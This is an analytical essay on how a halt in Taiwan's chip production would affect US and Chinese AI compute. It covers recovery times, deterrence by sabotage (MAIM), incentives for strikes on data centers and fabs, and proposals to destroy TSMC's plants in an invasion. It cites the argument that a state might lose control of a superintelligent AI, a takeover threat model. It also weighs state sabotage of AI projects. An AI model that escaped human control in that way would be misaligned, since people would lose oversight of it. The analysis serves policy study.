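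Distance favors the United States, as the location of its data centers showed. It is less certain that the number of sites does too, because the author's data on Chinese sites are sparse and the largest known campus seems to hold about 5 or 6% of national capacity in each country. The best evidence for the asymmetry is the size of the American stock. If the United States lost 90% of its 23 million H100e, it would still have 2.3 million, more than the 1.8 million that China had at home in spring 2026.

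The United States would also recover faster if chip plants kept working. If it kept receiving 14 to 37 million H100e a year, as it does now, it would replace a 90% loss in 7 to 18 months, provided it had buildings and power for the new chips. Without rentals, China adds 545,000 to 1.18 million H100e a year, counting smuggled chips and its own production. It would need 16 to 36 months to replace 90% of its 1.8 million H100e.

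The American rule of November 2026 has weakened the claim that China would damage its own supply. A halt in Taiwan would leave China about 50% short after a year if its firms could keep expanding their rentals, but only 10 to 13% short if the rule has already ended those rentals.

The rule also affects the assumption about China's share. Removing all rented chips from ChinaTalk's total lowers it from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100e, or from 14% to 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The author's reduction to 9% is therefore reasonable if the rule holds. If it fails, 14% is the better figure, and China would reach any given number of chips five or six months sooner at 2.6-fold annual growth. But the extra chips would be rented, and their replacements come from Taiwan, so a larger share would make China more exposed to a halt there.

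### If investors withdraw

The simulation assumes that the damaged country keeps buying chips on its original schedule. Its author concedes that private investors and insurers might refuse to pay for data centers that an enemy may destroy, and that the government would then have to decide whether to pay instead.

At Epoch AI's estimated construction costs, replacing 90% of the American stock would take very roughly $600 billion. If American firms halved their orders after such a loss, recovery would take 13 to 35 months instead of seven to 18, about as long as China would need if Beijing kept Chinese orders at their old level. The American advantage in recovery therefore depends on someone being willing to pay for the replacements.

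A fall in spending can cause long delays even if nothing is destroyed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of slower growth in OpenAI's computing power from about 2028, as the company's own spending forecasts implied. It measures AI by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the AI can complete with a given reliability. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years.

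These delays are longer than most of those in the simulation, mainly because Whitfill and colleagues rule out runaway software progress that no longer needs more chips, while the simulation depends on rapid software progress near its end.

### How much software progress depends on chips

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites studies in which software progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three to 60 each year. If losing chips didn't slow this progress, it would make up for a 90% loss of chips in about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. Either country would lose less if its software progress depended less on chips.

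Whitfill and colleagues argue that AI progress depends strongly on computing power. Time horizons and the computing power used for research both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If experiments on chips drive software progress, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. Adding human researchers to the model shrinks this reduction only slightly, from 50% to 45%.

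They checked part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members use nearly the same methods but different amounts of computing power. Within each family, time horizon rose with computing power roughly as the theory predicts. A single slope for all the models and tests explained about 91% of the variation within each group. But two families are a small sample, and the gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models.

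If Taiwan's plants stopped, their rule implies that AI progress would slow much more in the United States than in China, relative to each country's plans. In the low case for American losses, the American stock of chips would grow at less than a quarter of its planned rate in the first year, and progress would slow in proportion if research kept its share of the chips. In the high case, the stock would not grow at all. Without rentals, China's stock would grow at about half to four-fifths of its planned rate, though its planned rate was lower than the American one.

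The larger program may also lose more of its software gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help mainly at large scale. Developers that kept increasing their computing power became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers gained much less. A limit on chips could therefore slow software progress substantially, especially for developers that had planned to grow fastest.

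China can also learn from American software. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from the spread of the leader's methods. If the leader lost 90% of its research chips, its progress would slow by about 68%. The same loss would at first slow the follower by only about 13%, because most of its progress doesn't come from its own research. The 13% figure is probably too low, because in Gan's formula knowledge spreads without any chips, while a real follower would still need chips to train its models.

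Comparisons of Chinese and American models provide some evidence that methods spread quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the countries' best models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. If so, an advantage in chips gives a shorter lead than its size suggests, and an American loss would also slow China because it would have less to learn from.

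Even if the leader stopped completely, the follower in Gan's model would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. So an American standstill would help China most if China had plenty of its own chips.

### What Arizona and SMIC change

By 2028, Arizona's plants could reduce the American shortfall after a one-year halt in Taiwan from 31–62% to 21–50%. That is still well above China's 10–13%.

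Other foundries might also replace Taiwan's output faster than the construction schedules suggest. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that they would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. If they could then replace its whole output, American firms would lose about 20 months of deliveries in a complete halt at TSMC. That is probably too optimistic, because matching TSMC's volume is harder than matching its technology.

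SMIC is growing too. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese capacity for advanced chips to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, a third more than in 2026. If memory production keeps up, a larger share of China's potential loss will come from its own plants rather than Taiwan's.

Whether these plants matter in time depends on when the most important advances come. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the decisive period in 2027 and 2028, while SMIC is still catching up, and thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if sanctions remain poorly enforced. On that schedule, losing SMIC in 2028 would do China little harm in the race itself, but if the decisive period came in 2032, the same loss could be among the worst it could suffer.

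The timing of a halt in Taiwan's chip production also affects which country it would set back more. Today the United States would lose far more, because its plans depend on chips that TSMC hasn't made yet. But the United States will probably install enough chips for any given goal before China does. A halt after that point would not set back American progress toward that goal, while China would still be short of chips and would lose its smuggled supply. A higher goal would make the United States dependent on Taiwan again, because it would require more chips.

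### Pooling the surviving chips

A government could respond to a loss by giving most of the remaining chips to one developer. The simulation assigns 90% of the surviving chips, and 90% of all later ones, to the leading developer, which uses them only for research. This nearly cancels the delay from losing both installed chips and chip production. If only chip production stops, the leading developer can end up ahead of where it would have been without the attack.

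An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose the leading developer has 20% of its country's chips and uses half of them, or 10% of the national total, for research. If the country loses 90% of its chips and pools nine-tenths of the rest for the developer's research, the developer has 9% of the original total for research, almost as much as before. If the country loses only its future deliveries, the same pooling gives the developer 90%, nine times as much as before.

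The improvement arises partly because the simulation follows only one project, while the country's AI program also includes the developers and customers who would have to give up their chips. A government could also pool chips without being attacked, so the gain comes from the policy, which the loss only prompts.

Beijing could probably give the order faster. It already tells companies which foreign chips they may buy, and it is planning a national computing network. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk argues that the network could turn China's mixture of Ascends, smuggled Blackwells and rented clusters into a system that works at scale. This would be easiest for separate jobs, such as answering users' requests or running small experiments, which a network can send to whichever site has spare capacity.

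Using the same mixture to train one large model is much harder. The chips must exchange results constantly, so slow chips and slow connections hold up the rest. Epoch AI describes Huawei's 2025 chip supply as scattered across many developers and prone to defects, which makes large training runs difficult, though not impossible. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has suggested that China could use four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this and warns that a single total hides differences in what the chips can do.

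The U.S. government would face more legal obstacles, since private companies own the chips and have contracts with their customers. But five companies own most of the chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies. The government could give a developer more chips by changing who may use a data center, without moving any hardware. The United States would probably start later than China but gain more usable computing power, because its clusters are larger and more of its chips are the same kind.

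### Lost customers or lost research

A country that loses chips can also choose which work to stop. At full speed, a developer in Gan's model uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 5% for safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. It could lose 45% of its chips without cutting research if it stopped serving customers entirely.

If new chips stopped arriving, the same choice would raise the share of the developer's chips used for capability research from 50% to 95%. That increase equals about eight months of planned expansion at 2.6-fold annual growth. The developer can do this only once, and it would give up the revenue that helps pay for new chips. This could prolong a temporary shortage for an American company that depends on private investors.

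Chinese developers have less freedom to shift chips between research and services, because their chips are less interchangeable. Losing H20s or Ascends would mainly affect services. Losing smuggled Blackwells or rented clusters would do more harm to research, and a developer could not easily replace them with Ascends that were serving customers. Most American developers can use the same Nvidia chips or Google TPUs for either purpose.

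## Whether unequal losses deter a strike or invite one

A country with a lot to lose has a reason not to start an exchange of strikes, but its exposure also gives its rival a reason to attack. Which effect is stronger depends on what the attacker would gain, what it would lose to retaliation, and how well it can estimate both.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch its nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return.

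According to a passage quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a state that races to build superintelligence alone endangers its rivals however the race ends. If the state loses control of the AI, the AI may threaten everyone, and if it keeps control, it may dominate everyone else. On this argument, the rivals will disable the project before either happens, through covert operations that spoil training runs or, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centers. A state that expects this has less reason to race.

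Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. MAIM threatens sabotage before the racing state has attacked anyone, and the threat has to be very credible if the prize is large. Suppose a state gains V if it wins the race and loses L if sabotage stops it, and the chance of successful sabotage is q. On average, racing pays if:

(1 − q) × V > q × L

If the prize V is 100 and the loss L is 20, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than an 83% chance of success. If L is also 100, that threshold falls to 50%. The threat of sabotage is therefore weakest against a state that expects a very large prize and has little to lose.

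For sabotage itself to be rare, both sides also need something to lose. If only one country had an AI program worth protecting, the other could sabotage it without fear of a reply in kind. Iran's attack on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf was close to this case. The Intercept (2026) calls it the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. It came three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, so the threat of retaliation could do little to deter Iran. But the attack is weak evidence about MAIM because Iran was not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence.

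The American and Chinese programs both have something to lose, but the American one is much larger. If the United States lost 90% of its installed chips, it would still have more than China has at home, and new deliveries would soon replace the lost chips. A Chinese threat to American data centers is therefore weak unless China could keep destroying them. Stopping the supply of new chips would do more harm, but most of them come from Taiwan. China's most effective form of sabotage would therefore probably mean a war over Taiwan, a much bigger step than the covert operations MAIM begins with.

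### Whether anyone can see the race

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates MAIM as three premises and two conclusions. The first premise is that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. Delaney considers this about 70% likely because he expects China to become much more aware of what AI can do, though its establishment may struggle to take such predictions seriously. The second is that China will resort to sabotage if it expects this. Each premise assumes the ones before it are true, so the probabilities multiply. Even if the other two were also 70% likely, the chance that all three are true would be only about a third.

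He also doubts that advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power. An attempt to disable every warhead, even with swarms of tiny drones, would probably miss dozens. If so, a country that lost the AI race could still deter an attack, and would have less reason to risk a war to avoid losing it.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford and other critics object that nuclear deterrence depends on clear signals, which AI development doesn't give. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a satellite image of a growing data center doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) similarly suggests that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, may be neither a distinct event nor an observable one.

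Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 5% chance of making a real bid for dominance in any year. Intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of years without a bid. Over a thousand years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that struck at every alarm would be wrong about two times out of three.

Washington probably has a harder time assessing China's AI program than Beijing has assessing America's, because public data on Chinese data centers are sparse, while American firms announce new models to compete for customers. Those firms can still keep their best systems to themselves for a while.

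*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post by MAIM's proposers, suggests that states address the problem of observation by using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection. An AI system could examine a rival's code and report only whether the project complies with an agreement, which would protect the rival's other secrets. This would reduce false alarms if it worked, but the post treats the technology as still to be developed. Each side would also have to trust the inspecting system and believe that the other had no hidden project.

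A second defense, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, focuses on how easy sabotage is now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. This is good evidence that a state could do damage, but weaker evidence that the damage would last, and it doesn't help a government decide when to act.

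In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient to sabotage. They take their model from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. MAIM, by contrast, works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. The disagreement is about which danger is greater. Resilience makes a frightened rival less likely to attack, because it would gain little by striking first, but it also makes a reckless project harder to stop.

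### Would Beijing be tempted?

The argument that inequality invites an attack on Taiwan's chip supply has four steps:

1. The American AI program would lose more than the Chinese one if Taiwan's output stopped.
2. Beijing knows this.
3. Beijing would gain more from the American setback than the attack would cost it.
4. Beijing is therefore tempted to stop the output.

The United States would lose more capacity than China in absolute terms. Whether it would also lose a larger share of its planned capacity depends on the American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. If the rule holds, the United States would be 31 to 62% short of its planned capacity after a year, and China would be 10 to 13% short. If the rule fails, China would be about 50% short. By enforcing the rule, the United States therefore weakens one of China's reasons not to strike.

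Epoch AI estimates, though, that China's wider economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks as America's. Chinese leaders would have to answer for idle car and electronics factories as well as for the setback to AI.

Beijing can easily learn how much American firms depend on TSMC, because the company publishes the share of its revenue that comes from North America. It is much less clear whether Chinese leaders think about Taiwan in these terms. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. China's Taiwan Affairs Office said in December 2021 that reunification was "definitely not for TSMC". A government planning to seize the plants might have said the same, but other evidence also suggests that chips are not the motive. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris 2021), an article in the US Army War College's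 journal, attributes China's growing assertiveness to a military balance that has shifted in its favor and to Taiwan's weakening sense of a shared identity with the mainland, neither of which has much to do with chips.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that Beijing would gain more than it lost. After a year without Taiwanese chips, the United States would still have roughly nine to 13 times as much computing power as China has at home, compared with about 13 times in mid-2026. The attack would keep the American lead from growing to perhaps as much as 26 times, but China would remain far behind.

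But a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output, according to a January 2024 estimate by Bloomberg's economists. They put the cost of a blockade at about 5% of output.

| Estimated loss of output in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | about 10% | 5% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |

A war would cost China over $3 trillion. In the first year, the American program would go without 11.5 to 37 million H100e of chips, worth about $240 billion to $770 billion at Epoch AI's prices, including servers. Even if Beijing counted every dollar of hardware denied to the United States as a dollar gained, it would lose at least four times as much as it gained in a war, and more than twice as much in a blockade. The gap is wide, though these estimates are rough because they depend on how long the fighting lasts and who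 joins it.

Beijing may expect smaller losses from a war than the economists do. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told McKinney and Harris that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. Chinese strategists are also confident in short, limited wars, though McKinney and Harris point out that the wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 and the border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969 all failed politically. A quick victory would reduce military losses, but it wouldn't restart the chip plants or prevent sanctions. Foreign suppliers could also stop servicing the machines SMIC needs, so China might lose part of its own chip production.

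The plants also belong to neither rival. An attack on them would not be an attack on American territory, and Washington has never said clearly whether it would fight for Taiwan, so Beijing might be less afraid of direct retaliation. But an attack would hurt TSMC's customers in Japan and Europe, which could draw in governments that might otherwise have stayed out of the conflict, and Beijing would be destroying an industry in a place it claims as part of China. Covert sabotage would avoid some of these drawbacks but achieve less, because a short interruption has little effect on a program with millions of chips already installed.

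If Chinese leaders come to believe that an American superintelligence would end their rule, the comparison of costs no longer holds, and they might accept a loss of $3 trillion to delay it by even a year or two. But the choice may not be so stark. According to CNAS, a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, and might not always succeed. On present evidence, the imbalance in AI alone seems unlikely to cause a war over Taiwan, but it gives a leadership that already has other motives to invade one less reason for restraint.

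### Would Washington be tempted?

The United States has less reason to strike because it is ahead. It can also reduce China's computing power by law, as it is doing with rented chips.

American dependence on Taiwan is a strong reason for the United States not to strike China's chip plants. China could not replace the plants quickly, which might make them a tempting target, but they make at most about 0.9 million H100e a year by current estimates. Beijing could respond to a strike by stopping Taiwan's exports. The United States would then lose at least 11.5 million H100e in a year, about 13 times what it had denied to China. This reason for restraint will weaken as plants in Arizona open and China's own production grows.

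Washington would be most tempted to strike if it lost its lead, the case that Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers in the CNAS study. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the study as a call for bombing. In the executive summary, CNAS doesn't mention strikes but recommends an exercise in which officials work out when and how Washington could try to prevent a Chinese AGI. It also recommends better ways to track progress toward AGI, diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

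Stokes does discuss force in the body of the study. In the passages that TechRadar quotes, he considers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls the last option, missiles and bombs, "the most dangerous", with the greatest risk of escalation. So the study examines a strike as an option without recommending it, which is still a serious step for a think tank with close ties to the American government.

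Even after a Chinese breakthrough, a strike may be a poor choice for Washington. If the breakthrough was in software, American firms could use it on about ten times as many chips once they learned how it worked. Stealing the method would then do more for the United States than destroying the Chinese data centers, and would carry less risk of nuclear war. A strike would make more sense if China were already running a dangerous system, but by then the system might be running in several places.

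*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an angry editorial in China's state-run Global Times, calls talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stresses that both countries have nuclear weapons. It warns that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat. The editorial is about an American proposal and does not set out Chinese military doctrine or what China itself might do. Still, it is a bad sign for MAIM, which requires both governments to regard some sabotage as an acceptable alternative to war.

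### Fabs that an invader could not use

Many people in Taiwan and abroad believe that the island's chip industry protects it, an idea known as the "Silicon Shield". China would not want to lose the chips, and the United States has an interest in defending the place that makes them. McKinney and Harris took the title of their article from a Chinese proverb, "Beneath a broken nest, how can any egg stay whole?" They wanted to make certain that China would lose the chips if it attacked.

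The 2021 paper "Broken Nest" distinguishes two ways to deter an invasion of Taiwan. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that it would fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that even a successful invasion would do it more harm than good. The paper argues that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened, so denial is losing its credibility. It proposes instead that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants once an invasion began, perhaps through an automatic mechanism so that Beijing couldn't hope for Taiwan to back down. The United States would plan to evacuate the engineers and lead sanctions on chip exports to China. Taiwan would also publicize plans to fire missiles at chip plants on the mainland.

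McKinney and Harris proposed the destruction of the plants as one of several threats and did not expect any of them to work alone. Beijing would also face long resistance from Taiwan's people and the possibility that Japan, South Korea or Australia would build nuclear weapons. Washington, meanwhile, would make peace more tolerable for China by stating that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence. McKinney and Harris cited a precedent for threatening to destroy the plants: Sweden's threat in the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded.

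The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects to the plan to destroy TSMC because Taiwan needs the company's chips to make missiles for its defense. This objection is weak for a short war, because a wafer takes months to become a finished chip. A stronger objection is that the plan could harm Taiwan more than China by ruining the industry Taiwan's economy depends on. The National Interest adds that a threat is not effective just because it would hurt the side that makes it. Beijing might doubt that Taiwan would destroy its most valuable company, especially if surrender offered a chance to keep it.

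The magazine prefers a chip embargo. McKinney and Harris had already included sanctions in their plan, but Washington has since carried out much of this threat for AI chips, and it cannot deter an invasion by threatening to withhold accelerators that it already withholds. An embargo on ordinary chips would still hurt China. According to a figure McKinney and Harris cite, Chinese plants made only 6% of the semiconductors used in China in 2020. That share has probably risen, but the country still imports many of the chips in its cars, phones and machines.

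Some American officials have considered making the threat on Taiwan's behalf. Elbridge Colby, whom President Trump nominated for a senior Pentagon post, had argued that China must not get the plants and that the United States should not leave their destruction to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*. Beijing might find an American threat easier to believe than a Taiwanese one. But McKinney and Harris's plan depends on the United States not doing anything China would see as an act of war, and bombing the plants during an invasion would surely count as one.

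Carrying out the threat would harm the American AI program less than it seems. An occupation would probably end chip deliveries to the United States anyway, so destroying the plants would mainly remove the chance of a settlement that restored supply. China would also lose less than the proposal assumes, because captured plants might not run without foreign parts and software.

McKinney and Harris concede that nationalism might stop China's leaders from weighing losses at all, but point out that Beijing has tolerated Taiwan's separation for decades and has economic goals for 2035 and 2049 that an invasion could ruin. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not want Taiwan back at that time, because it was "not wantable".

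The more chips the United States makes at new plants in Arizona, the less it would lose by destroying the plants in Taiwan, which makes a threat to destroy them more believable. But it would also have less reason to defend Taiwan for the sake of its chips.
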